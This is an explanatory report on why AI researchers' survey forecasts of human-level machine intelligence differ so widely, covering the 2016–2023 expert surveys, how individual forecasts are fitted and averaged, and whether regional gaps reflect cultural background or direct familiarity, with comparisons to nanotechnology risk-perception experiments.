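# Why AI experts disagree about when human-level AI will arrive: cultural background or direct familiarity

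## What the surveys ask and how far experts disagree

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of when machines will match or surpass people across the full range of human work. Nobody has an established method for making these estimates well, so much of the literature consists of surveys in which researchers ask specialists for their best guess. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports 19 known surveys of this kind, the earliest from 1972. Most of the specialists work in the same field and can read the same papers, but they disagree widely. Some expect human-level AI within a few years, others expect it after more than a century, and a few answer "never".

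Most of the evidence on why experts disagree comes from four surveys, sent in 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023 to researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. All four surveys asked nearly the same question.

### The milestone

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and later surveys mostly kept its terms. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They deliberately set a high bar. The earlier survey on which they modelled their definition required only a machine that could carry out most human professions about as well as a typical person. Under the newer definition, a system that writes better novels than any novelist but cannot wire a house does not qualify, nor does one that can do both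 but costs ten times as much as human workers.

The 2022 and 2023 wording adds instructions to ignore tasks where being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury, to consider what is feasible rather than what firms will adopt, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Someone who answers "2100" because companies are slow to change, or because a war seems likely, has answered a different question. It is hard to know how many respondents do this. Some respondents also get a question about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The answers to this question are more than sixty years later, even though it seems to describe almost the same event.

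### From three answers to a curve

The surveys ask each respondent for three estimates because a single date would hide how sure the person is. Half the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years must pass before HLMI is that likely. The other half see three periods, usually 10, 20 and 40 years, and give the chance of HLMI within each. The second format produces later dates.

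Analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero today and climb towards 100%. A least-squares fit picks the curve with the smallest total squared distance from the three answers. Only the shape and scale can be adjusted, so the curve usually passes near the three answers without touching all of them. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that for a minority of respondents the fit is so poor that it nearly ignores their 10% or 90% answer, but that a more flexible curve barely changes the group result.

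The last step is to average. If F₁(t), F₂(t) and so on are the individual curves, each giving one person's probability of HLMI within t years, the aggregate forecast for N people is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

and its headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

An invented example with three respondents illustrates this. Respondent A is given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and answers 4, 10 and 20 years. Respondent B is given periods of 10, 20 and 40 years and answers 10%, 25% and 60%. Respondent C is given the same periods as B and answers 1%, 3% and 10%. The fitted curves are roughly as follows.

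| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years | Within 80 years | Reaches 50% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 10 years |
| B | 9% | 26% | 59% | 91% | 34 years |
| C | 1% | 3% | 10% | 29% | 126 years |
| Aggregate | 20% | 40% | 56% | 73% | 30 years |

The aggregate date of 30 years matches none of the three individual forecasts. It also differs from the average of their dates, which is 57 years and would become infinite if one person answered "never". Averaging probabilities avoids that problem because each person's answer for a given year must lie between 0% and 100%, which limits how far it can move the group's figure. But the resulting curve mixes each person's own doubt with the disagreement between people. In the example, the aggregate passes 10% after about six and a half years, almost entirely because of A's forecast. At that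 point, B and C put the chance at about 2% on average.

There are other ways to combine the curves. Zhang and colleagues took the medians of the shape and scale numbers separately. Adamczewski prefers the median probability in each year, though he has very low confidence that it is the better option. In the invented case, both methods return B's curve, which reaches 50% at a similar date but climbs much more steeply. In the real 2019 data, too, the choice of method hardly changed the year of the 50% point but did change the tails. The choice therefore has little effect on the headline dates, at least for HLMI, but it does affect how confident the group looks.

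### The four surveys

The 2016, 2019 and 2022 surveys drew on two conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, earlier called NIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The 2023 survey added four venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys together.

| Survey | Authors invited | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by |
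|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634, two conferences | 352 (21%) | 2061 |
| 2019 | 2,652, two conferences | 524 (20%), 296 with usable forecasts | 2060 |
| 2022 | a random half of authors at two conferences | 738 (17%) | 2060 |
| 2023 | about 20,000, six venues | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 |

In 2016 the aggregate gave a 50% chance within 45 years and a 10% chance within 9, and it hardly moved over the next six years. Some accounts give 2059 for the 2022 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors*, a 2024 preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, attributes the difference to small changes in code and data cleaning. The 2019 figure fits the pattern less neatly than the table suggests. Zhang and colleagues asked new respondents when machines could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is an easier target than "every task", and on its own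 should have produced an earlier date. They also combined the answers using their median method, which gives 2058 when applied to the 2016 answers.

The same team surveyed the 2016 respondents again and could match 49 of them across the two surveys. This group's forecast moved from 2062 to 2076 when they answered the original question again. The change is large, but with only 49 people it is not statistically significant.

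Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the aggregate 50% date moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the 10% date moved from 2029 to 2027. The new venues do not explain the shift, since in 2023 authors from the two original conferences and authors from the other four venues gave 50% dates about a quarter of a year apart. ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters on AI safety had appeared in the meantime. The survey design cannot separate the effect of using the new systems, which would be familiarity, from the effect of hearing everyone talk about them, which would be closer to culture.

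In every round, more than three-quarters of those invited did not respond, so the respondents may not be representative. For 2023, Grace and colleagues offered $50, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and compared a sample of 369 respondents with 589 people who had not replied. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. The 2016 respondents were also less senior than the non-respondents, with fewer citations and an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1. The surveys therefore underrepresent senior people and people inside companies, who are plausibly the closest to the technology. There is less evidence that they overrepresent enthusiasts for the subject, since only 7.6% of the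 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive.

No newer round has replaced these figures. AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, ran another in 2024, but its methods *FAQ* still lists the results as "coming soon". A review from April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), treats the 2023 survey as the latest large one. As of late 2026, expert forecasts range from next year to mid-century, though for different milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers, a narrower milestone than HLMI, in 2027. The median expert forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) was 2050 for AI that outperforms strong professionals at non-physical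 work, assuming such AI arrives before 2100.

The 2023 dates show what researchers believed three years ago, and are a poor guide to the technology now. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Todd found that AI experts underestimated progress, but by less than superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions.

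### The size of the disagreement

The headline dates make the field look more settled than it is. In the individual forecasts that Grace and colleagues plotted from their 2016 survey, some respondents were nearly certain that HLMI would arrive within about twenty years, while others gave it only a small chance even by the end of the century. This difference affects whether someone should plan for HLMI during their career or can reasonably leave it to later generations.

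Adamczewski separated the 2023 answers by question format, so the difference in format doesn't affect these figures. Among respondents who estimated when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, the median answer was 20 years. The 15th percentile was 7 years and the 85th was 50, about seven times as long. Among those who gave a probability of HLMI within 40 years, the median was 50%, the 15th percentile was 10% and the 85th was 95%.

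Adamczewski looked for two camps in the HLMI answers and found a skewed but continuous range of opinion instead. On full automation of labour, however, respondents' probabilities for the later part of this century cluster near 0% and near 100%.

In published charts, the shaded band around the aggregate forecast shows how precisely the survey estimates the average. The band is much thinner for 2023 than for 2022 because the sample grew. Individual forecasts did not converge, though the thinner band can give that impression.

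Many respondents seem unaware of how unusual their own view might be. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, reports that more than half of respondents in 2016 thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI. In 2023 the share was 44%, with 46% choosing "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". Given the spread of actual answers, many of those who chose "not much" must be wrong. They may talk mostly to colleagues who share their view, or the subject may rarely come up.

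### Three explanations, and what stands for each

One possible explanation is cultural background, meaning beliefs and habits of judgement that people pick up from the people and institutions around them where they study or work. On this view, few researchers have much evidence about a machine that does not exist yet, so they fall back on what those around them take for granted. Another is direct familiarity, meaning first-hand contact with what they are forecasting, through working on it, using it, following its progress or thinking about the question at length. People would then disagree because they have seen different things, or have reasoned about them for different lengths of time. A third possible explanation is that many respondents had no forecast before taking the survey, and put together an answer on the spot from whatever the wording suggested. Each explanation can be true of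 different people, or of the same person on different questions.

No survey measures culture directly, so region of education, the part of the world where a respondent took a first degree, serves as a rough proxy. The surveys show a lasting gap by region, with people educated in Asia expecting HLMI sooner than people educated in North America. Grace and colleagues note that many of their Asian respondents had since moved to study or work elsewhere, so the item records where a person was at about twenty but not the research environment they work in now. It also doesn't measure what people in that region believed.

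There are more indirect measures of familiarity. The surveys, or background checks by the researchers who ran them, record a respondent's field, seniority (years since starting a doctorate, or years in the field) and number of citations. These all indicate how familiar someone is with AI research, but they are much weaker evidence of how much that person has thought about AI timelines. A highly cited specialist in optimisation theory may never have spent an hour considering when machines will do every job.

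A separate item asks how much thought the respondent has given to when HLMI will arrive. In 2016, 6% answered "very little", 27% "a little", 28% "a moderate amount", 31% "a lot" and 8% "a great deal". A companion item on the social effects of such machines defines "a little" as the subject having come up in conversation a few times, and "a lot" as having thought about it enough to have views of one's own. If the 2016 respondents read their scale in the same way, about a third of them had barely considered the question before the survey asked them for dates.

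Surveys can test some of these explanations better than others. Organisers assign question wording at random, so when two formats produce different dates, the format caused the difference. They can't randomly assign researchers to a university in Beijing or Boston, or to ten years of thinking about HLMI. A gap between such groups may be a selection effect, meaning that it reflects who joins each group rather than what members learn there. For example, people who already expect HLMI soon have a good reason to think about it a great deal.

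## The argument that forecasts made far from the evidence follow culture

The cultural explanation starts from the fact that nobody can learn the date of HLMI by trial and error. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. People who forecast HLMI get very little feedback on whether they are right.
2. Most AI researchers have few data that bear on the date, even though they know a great deal about AI.
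3. People who lack data borrow their views from those around them.
4. Forecasts should therefore differ between communities by more than the evidence available to those communities does.

The argument appears mostly in scattered remarks. Katja Grace, who led the 2016 survey, came closest to stating it in full in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (Filan, 2021), when Filan asked her why researchers educated in Asia and in North America gave such different dates. She had no firm answer, but was tempted to say that such views are "more informed by cultural things than a lot of data", and that culture probably matters more when people have little contact with what they are estimating.

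Grace took the fact that opinions were "all over the place" as another sign of culture. But Grace also said that both regional groups probably contained people who expected HLMI very soon and others who expected it much later, so respondents could not be following each other's opinions much. If so, it is unclear how culture could determine their forecasts. Wide disagreement does suggest that most forecasts don't rest on good shared evidence, but it gives little indication of what they rest on instead.

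### How well the premises hold up

The premise about feedback is the easiest to defend. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who answered "2061" in 2016 has not yet found out whether they were right. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* says that AI predictions seem to depend heavily on personal judgement and much less on explicit procedures that others could check for bias.

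Forecasters do get some feedback, though. The 2016 survey also included narrow tasks such as folding laundry and playing the video game StarCraft, and respondents expected many of these within about ten years, which is soon enough to check. Grace told Filan that if HLMI were only five years away, it would be surprising if almost everyone in the field thought it was much further off. So the premise is strongest for distant dates and weakens as HLMI gets closer. Grace said this before ChatGPT was released, and researchers now have far more contact with capable general systems than they did then.

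Grace is also the main source for the premise about data. In an earlier interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *How well can we actually predict the future?*), Grace described the respondents as experts on AI but said that the timing of HLMI was not closely related to their expertise. A researcher may know why one training method works better than another without knowing how many more improvements HLMI requires. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a similar gap in a survey of AI experts. Many of them were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. That survey is about how dangerous AI might be, so it supports the premise only by analogy.

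The premise that researchers borrow their views has the least direct support. In the 2018 interview, Robert Wiblin suggested that researchers in one country give similar answers because they are "all reading the same things". If so, a second American's forecast adds little to the first's, and the aggregate forecast depends on how many people from each region replied. But neither Wiblin nor Grace had evidence of what respondents read.

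Grace had heard another cultural explanation, based on norms. Optimism about AI may be more acceptable in Asia, while American researchers may remember how people laughed at earlier enthusiasts. Such norms affect what people are willing to write down, so two researchers with the same private expectation could give different dates. Learning more about AI wouldn't necessarily remove that difference. Several people had also suggested to Grace that researchers feel a greater need to sound calm when the field is doing well. If so, good news about AI could make some forecasts more cautious.

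There is some evidence that culture affects what people want from AI. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, surveyed Chinese, European American and African American respondents about their ideal AI. Chinese respondents cared less than European Americans about controlling AI and more about connecting with it, and African Americans' answers had features of both. It seems plausible that people who want different things from a technology also expect it at different times, but the researchers did not ask about dates.

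### A simple model of borrowed beliefs

A small model shows what the argument implies. Suppose a researcher starts with a belief S, in years from now, that is common in the region where they studied. The evidence, which everyone shares, points to E years. The researcher's forecast F is a weighted mix of the two on a logarithmic scale, with a weight w between 0 and 1 on the evidence:

log F = (1 − w) log S + w log E

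The logarithmic scale treats the step from 10 to 20 years as equal to the step from 40 to 80. That seems reasonable for a subject on which people disagree by multiples. If the starting beliefs of two regions differ by a factor r, the evidence cancels out when one forecast is divided by the other, and the forecasts differ by a factor of

r^(1 − w)

In an invented example, region A starts from 20 years, region B starts from 60, and the evidence points to 30. Here r is 3.

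| Weight on evidence | Forecast in A | Forecast in B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 years | 60 years | 3 |
| 0.2 | 22 years | 52 years | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 24 years | 42 years | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 28 years | 34 years | 1.25 |
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 1 |

Most of the original difference remains when the weight w is 0.2, and most of it is gone when w is 0.8. On this view, direct familiarity matters because it raises w.

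The size of a regional gap is not enough to determine w, because no survey has measured S, the factor by which starting beliefs differ. In 2016, the forecast was 30 years for respondents educated in Asia and 74 for those educated in North America, a gap of about 2.5-fold. A 3-fold difference in starting beliefs with a weight just under 0.2 would produce that gap, but so would a 6-fold difference with a weight of 0.5. Comparing the gap on two questions, one close to researchers' work and one far from it, is more informative, but it requires assuming that starting beliefs differ by about the same factor on both.

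#### If people don't copy their neighbours

The example assumes that everyone in a region starts from the same belief. In reality, starting beliefs vary within a region, so suppose each person's is the regional figure multiplied or divided by a personal factor. If regional figures differ by a factor of 3 and the typical personal factor is 4, giving the evidence a weight of 0.2 reduces the regional gap to a factor of 2.4 and the personal factor to 3. A weight of 0.8 reduces them to 1.25 and 1.3.

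The regional gap and the spread inside each region therefore grow and shrink together as w changes, and both are larger when people have little contact with the evidence. Whether a region forms a visible cluster depends instead on how closely people copy their neighbours, because copying makes the personal factor small compared with the regional one. If everyone guesses alone, the regions have no distinct starting beliefs and r is 1, so knowing little produces a very wide spread everywhere but no regional gap.

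This is a problem for the argument as Grace put it. Little contact with the evidence might make forecasts cluster or spread out, and premise 3 has to specify which.

#### If regions see different evidence

The model also assumes that E is the same everywhere. Grace raised the possibility in 2018 that the gap exists because AI really was going well in China, and Wiblin suggested that researchers there were noticing how fast research spending was rising. If the evidence in one region points to a date q times later than the evidence in the other, the forecasts differ by

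r^(1 − w) × q^w

If r is 3 and q is 2, both in the same direction, the gap is 2.8-fold at a weight of 0.2 and still 2.2-fold at a weight of 0.8. Close contact with the technology hardly reduces the gap because the two groups are in contact with different things.

It is debatable how much the evidence could differ between countries. Survey respondents publish at the same conferences and can read each other's papers. Filan pointed out that news has also had plenty of opportunity to spread, because so many researchers move to another continent after their first degree. Grace conceded that this mixing also makes it harder for separate regional beliefs to survive. But researchers also learn from budgets, employers and products, which vary by country.

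Groups can also differ without their members copying each other if they attract different people. AI Impacts found that the median person working on artificial general intelligence, meaning human-like AI with broad abilities, predicted human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that area. Selection is a natural explanation, because someone who thinks a goal is a century away has less reason to work on it. It is a less natural explanation for differences between regions, because few people choose their first university with HLMI in mind. Still, researchers who publish at leading conferences are a small and unusual part of each region's researchers, and they may be unusual in different ways from region to region.

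### Near and far thinking

In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), the psychologists Trope and Liberman propose that people think more abstractly about things that are further from their direct experience. Something can be distant because it is far away in time or space, because it involves another person's perspective, or because it is hypothetical. They argue that these kinds of distance are related in people's minds and have similar effects on prediction, preference and action.

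HLMI is hypothetical, and most survey respondents expect it to be decades away. Someone asked when a robot will fold laundry can picture cloth, grippers and the ways a shirt gets tangled. Machines that do every task better than people are harder to picture in such detail, so respondents may fall back on a general sense of how fast technology moves. Grace suggests a similar effect as one possible reason respondents gave later dates for automating all occupations than for HLMI. The survey first asked them to consider particular jobs, and a person who has just thought about everything a surgeon does may find automation harder to imagine.

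The economist Robin Hanson, who popularised the theory under the labels "near" and "far", has argued that opinions about far things have few practical consequences for the people who hold them, so people can use them to make a good impression on others. The theory alone doesn't explain why far opinions would follow culture, since two people in the same department could have quite different general impressions of technology. But if people choose far opinions partly for how they look to others, people in the same community will tend to choose similar ones.

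Hanson also tried asking researchers about something closer to their own experience: how much progress towards human-level performance they had seen in their subfield. He then extrapolated from their answers. As Grace recalled to Filan, Hanson's small informal survey pointed to HLMI hundreds of years away, while people asked directly say about 40 years. The 2016 survey included the same exercise and got a result reasonably close to the direct answers, but the answers of respondents who had been in the field a long time again implied hundreds of years. Asking about lived experience can therefore give a very different date, though not necessarily a better one, since the extrapolation fails if progress speeds up, and many of the 2016 respondents reported that it had.

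There is firmer evidence that people judge unfamiliar technologies differently. In *Affect and Cognition in Attitude Formation toward Familiar and Unfamiliar Attitude Objects*, Van Giesen, Fischer and colleagues (2015) showed 1,870 Dutch consumers short descriptions of ordinary technologies, such as solar cells, and of versions that used nanotechnology, which engineers materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Participants rated their emotions, their beliefs about usefulness and harm, and their overall opinion of each. For the unfamiliar nanotechnology versions, overall opinions depended more on feelings than on beliefs. For the familiar versions, people who enjoy reasoning relied more on reasoning, and people who trust their intuition relied more on feeling.

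This roughly fits the assumption that w rises with familiarity. But a feeling can be personal as easily as cultural, so the study doesn't show that unfamiliarity makes neighbours agree.

### The nanotechnology experiments

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and several colleagues compared culture and familiarity more directly. Opinion polls had found that most Americans knew little about nanotechnology and the few who knew more tended to like it. Some researchers inferred that support would grow as people learned more. Kahan's group suspected that people would instead interpret new information according to their values, a tendency the group calls cultural cognition.

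In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) tested this on 1,862 Americans in December 2006. About 1,500 read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on its possible benefits and one on its possible risks, in random order. The benefits included better treatments and cheaper energy, and the risks included harm from inhaled particles and invisible monitoring devices. Everyone then said whether the benefits or the risks were greater, and whether they were slightly or much greater. Comparing separate groups avoids a weakness of before-and-after designs, in which people may change their answers to seem open-minded.

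The researchers measured values on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. Hierarchical individualists tend to dismiss claims that a technology is dangerous, partly because such claims invite restrictions on business. Egalitarian communitarians are more suspicious of industry and tend to accept those claims.

On the scale below, 1 means that the risks greatly outweigh the benefits and 4 means that the benefits greatly outweigh the risks.

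| Group | Definition only | With balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Already familiar with nanotechnology | 3.23 | 3.11 |
| Unfamiliar with nanotechnology | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

Reading about nanotechnology moved the two cultural groups apart but made almost no difference to the overall average. Among people who had been unfamiliar with it, some became more worried and others less, in line with their values. On the familiarity account, they should have become more favourable on average.

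Kahan and colleagues also explained why the earlier polls had been misleading. Among people who read only the definition, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group was also less worried about private gun ownership, mad cow disease and gay marriage, which familiarity with nanotechnology would not explain. Individualists were more likely to have heard of nanotechnology (odds about 1.4 times higher for each point on the scale), and they also tend to worry less about technological risk. The same values could have produced both the familiarity and the approval. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan described the polls as "confusing cause with effect". The published version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), reports no support for the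 familiarity hypothesis.

In a follow-up experiment on whom people listen to, Braman, Kahan and colleagues presented arguments about nanotechnology as coming from fictional policy experts with recognisable values. People tended to adopt the position of the expert who seemed to share their values, even when the researchers had that expert argue against what people with those values normally believe. When the experts' values no longer predicted their positions, the cultural divide disappeared. This is the best evidence for premise 3, because people took a view from someone they identified with and knew little else about the question.

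#### What carries over to AI forecasts

The main experiment fits the AI argument less well than it first appears to. Americans who had read only the definition had little contact with nanotechnology, which is when the argument predicts culture should matter most. Yet at that stage the cultural groups gave almost the same average answers. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) reports that 90% had an opinion, although about 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, so the similarity wasn't simply a result of people declining to answer.

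The difference appeared when people got information. In the model's terms, culture had little effect on S but affected how people read E. If AI researchers respond similarly, the regional gap should widen as they learn more, which is the opposite of what premises 1 to 3 suggest. The warning about selection carries over better, since it applies equally to researchers who have thought hard about HLMI.

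The experiments may also show less about culture and familiarity than Kahan's group concluded. Besley (2010) reviewed the wider literature in *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* and found that studies repeatedly link awareness with approval. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found slightly more positive views among people who said they were more aware, and surveys in Germany and France appeared to show the same after allowing for several other influences. In another American experiment, some people who had no opinion came to see more benefits than risks after reading a few paragraphs of basic information. However, they were disproportionately men, Republicans and people with more education, which is partly consistent with Kahan's view. Besley also notes that trust and general attitudes to science often predict opinions about nanotechnology. These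 attitudes might come from culture, but also from personal experience.

The effects in the main experiment are also small. The two cultural groups each moved 0.16 on a scale from 1 to 4, and only about 350 people received the balanced information. In another report on the same experiment, *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues found that emotional reactions explained more of the variation in people's views than any other influence. Many people could therefore have made up their answers on the spot from a personal feeling.

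The experiment also may not have tested direct familiarity. Reading two paragraphs is very different from working on a technology for ten years, and Kahan and Rejeski themselves describe the laboratory conditions as remote from real nanotechnology research. The participants were members of the public weighing benefits against risks, where values have an obvious role, whereas the date of HLMI is a factual matter, however uncertain. All the participants were also Americans, so "culture" here means a set of values that divides people within one country. *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication*, a review, reports the criticism that cultural cognition never clearly defines culture and conflates it with values, worldviews and political ideology. A regional difference in AI forecasts would need to come from something else, such as national expectations about technology, which these experiments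 did not measure.

The experiments make it plausible that people adopt the views of those they identify with when a technology is unfamiliar, but they provide little support for the claim that familiarity removes this effect.

### Where the explanations predict different things

All three explanations allow for large disagreement, so the headline spread of dates cannot decide between them. They differ on more specific comparisons.

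| Comparison | Cultural background | Direct familiarity | Answers made on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the same region and in different regions | Agreement within regions, a large gap between them | Spread within regions that follows experience | Wide spread in every region, little or no gap |
| Equally experienced people from different regions | The gap remains, though experience may shrink it | No gap, unless the regions see different evidence | No stable gap |
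| More and less experienced people from the same region | Similar dates | Different dates, with the same pattern in each region | Similar average dates, but firmer answers from those who have thought about it |
| Questions close to daily work and questions far from it | A smaller gap on close questions | More agreement on close questions among people who do that work | Less effect of wording on close questions |
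| The same question in different words | Small changes, and the same gap each time | Small changes, especially among experienced people | Large changes |
| People before and after they receive the same information | A smaller gap if culture only sets the starting belief, a larger one if it also affects how people read evidence | Forecasts move closer together | Forecasts move towards whatever the material suggests |

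A regional gap that shrinks on familiar questions fits the cultural argument, but it also fits the view that people forecast better when they know more. Comparing equally experienced people from different regions separates culture from familiarity more cleanly, provided experience is measured well. Clustering tests only whether people copy those around them. If views vary nearly as much within each region as across the whole field, most researchers probably aren't taking their dates from their neighbours, even if they have almost no data of their own.

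## Differences by region of education

The gap between the forecasts of respondents educated in Asia and those educated in North America is the strongest evidence that culture shapes the forecasts. The gap is hard to dispute, but it is much less clear that culture causes it.

### The gap in 2016

The 2016 aggregate forecast was 30 years (2046) for respondents educated in Asia and 74 years (2090) for those educated in North America. Grace and colleagues found almost the same difference between the two countries with the most respondents, with forecasts of 28 years for China and 76 for the United States.

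These figures come from small groups. There were 259 answers to the HLMI question. If each region's share was the same as in the whole sample, about 80 of them came from people educated in Asia and about 65 from people educated in North America. Grace and colleagues therefore checked the difference with a regression, which estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding others constant. For each person, they took the number of years until that person's own curve reached 50%, and modelled its natural logarithm:

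log(years) = a + b(region) + effects of gender, citations, seniority and question format

Asia is the reference region, so its coefficient b is zero. Adding b to the logarithm of the years multiplies the years by e^b, where e is about 2.718. The coefficient for North America is 1.05, and e^1.05 is about 2.86. So if a respondent educated in Asia expected HLMI in 20 years, an otherwise similar respondent educated in North America would typically expect it in about 57 years.

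| Region of education | Coefficient (standard error) | Forecast compared with Asia | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 1.05 (0.21) | 2.9 times as long | 1.9 to 4.3 |
| Europe | 0.52 (0.22) | 1.7 times as long | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Middle East | −0.23 (0.37) | 0.8 times as long | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Elsewhere | −0.27 (0.58) | 0.8 times as long | 0.2 to 2.4 |

The standard error indicates how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another, and the plausible range extends about two standard errors each way. The North American coefficient is five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues also used robust regression, which gives unusual answers less weight, so a handful of North Americans who expected HLMI in a thousand years could not have produced this result.

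Seniority and citations did not predict the forecast dates, and the regional gap remained after controlling for both. This favours culture over familiarity as the explanation. However, the regression left out how much thought respondents had given to HLMI, so it does not show that people who know the question equally well still disagree by region.

Respondents who had studied in the Middle East gave dates at least as early as those educated in Asia. Those educated in Europe were in between, and those educated in North America gave the latest dates. People often describe this gap as Asian optimism, but it looks as much like North American caution. Only about 7% of respondents had studied in the Middle East, so their position is uncertain, but an explanation that refers only to China or East Asia may focus on the wrong region.

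### The gap in later surveys

The 2019 survey found the same order, with people educated in Asia giving the earliest forecasts, followed by those educated in Europe and then North America. Zhang and colleagues used North America as the reference region and estimated a coefficient of −0.47 for Asia (standard error 0.23). They describe forecasts from people educated in Asia as 49% shorter, but this seems to treat a logarithmic coefficient as a percentage. A coefficient of −0.47 means 38% shorter. Equivalently, forecasts from people educated in North America were about 1.6 times as long as those from people educated in Asia, with a plausible range from just above 1 to 2.5.

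The paper is somewhat inconsistent about how firm this result is. According to the text, only question format predicted the dates once the model included every characteristic, but the accompanying table also marks Asia as significant, with a coefficient of −0.50. Zhang and colleagues add that none of their significant results would survive Holm's correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers run many tests, because some will look significant by chance. Their full model had more than a dozen characteristics, so the caution is reasonable. The 2019 gap would be weak evidence on its own, but it is more convincing as a repeat of the 2016 result, since researchers had already identified this comparison in the earlier survey.

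Grace and colleagues report that in both 2022 and 2023, people educated in Asia again expected HLMI significantly sooner than people educated in North America. They don't give regional dates for 2022. For 2023 they plot separate curves for 624 respondents educated in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 elsewhere, and the curve for Asia is the earliest. People educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined, which is the only regional difference they state in years.

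| Survey | Groups compared | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Asia and North America | 44 years, or a factor of 2.9 in the regression |
| 2019 | Asia and North America, on an easier milestone | A factor of 1.6 |
| 2022 | Asia and North America | Significant, but with no published figure |
| 2023 | Asia and all other regions combined | 11 years |

#### Whether the gap has shrunk

The 44-year and 11-year gaps in the table compare different groups, so the table does not show a fall from 44 years to 11. The 44-year gap is between the large groups with the earliest and latest forecasts. The 11-year gap is between the group with the earliest forecasts and a mixed group that includes many Europeans, whose forecasts fell between the two extremes in the surveys with published figures for them.

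The 2016 regression allows a fairer, though rough, comparison. The average coefficient for regions outside Asia, weighted by the number of respondents from each, is about 0.63, which corresponds to a factor of 1.9. If respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, those educated elsewhere expected it in about 56, so the 2016 gap under the 2023 definition was about 26 years rather than 44.

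The general forecast also moved closer, from 45 years away in 2016 to 24 in 2023, so the same proportional disagreement now spans fewer years. People educated in Asia made up 39% of the 2023 respondents in the regional comparison. An 11-year gap around a 24-year forecast therefore implies about 17 years for them and 28 for everyone else, a ratio of about 1.6.

On this estimate, the gap in years fell by more than half, but the proportional gap fell only from about 1.9 to 1.6. Sampling error could easily account for a change that small. Comparing Asia directly with North America gives a larger drop, from 2.9 in 2016 to 1.6 in 2019, but this drop is just short of the usual threshold for significance. Much of the 2019 data is also not directly comparable with the 2016 and 2022 surveys, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

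The gap in years has almost certainly narrowed, but it is still unknown whether people from different regions disagree proportionally less. Anyone with some time could probably find out, since the anonymised data from the 2023 survey is public.

### What region of education measures

Zhang and colleagues note that using the place of a first degree to infer origin may misclassify up to 20% of people. Such errors usually make the measured gap between groups smaller than the real one. If a tenth of each group belonged in the other, the measured gap would be 80% of the real one on the logarithmic scale, and a measured factor of 2.9 would correspond to a real factor of about 3.7.

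The "Asia" category is a more serious problem because it combines China, India, Japan, Korea and many other countries, which have no obvious shared belief about when machines will match people. The Chinese forecast in 2016 was close to the Asian one, but this is weak evidence about the other countries if Chinese respondents were a large part of the group.

Culture could affect forecasts through early education, in which case the place of a first degree is the right thing to measure, but if it acts through current colleagues, place of work would matter more. The 2016 and 2019 regressions do not include the country where respondents work, so they cannot compare the two.

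*Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021), a study of migration based on the 2019 survey, reports where respondents lived. Of the 452 whose country of residence was known, 209 lived in the United States and only 21 in China. China was the only Asian country among the seven with the most respondents. In the 2016 survey, three in ten respondents had a first degree from Asia. Many of the respondents the surveys count as Asian therefore probably work alongside the people they disagree with.

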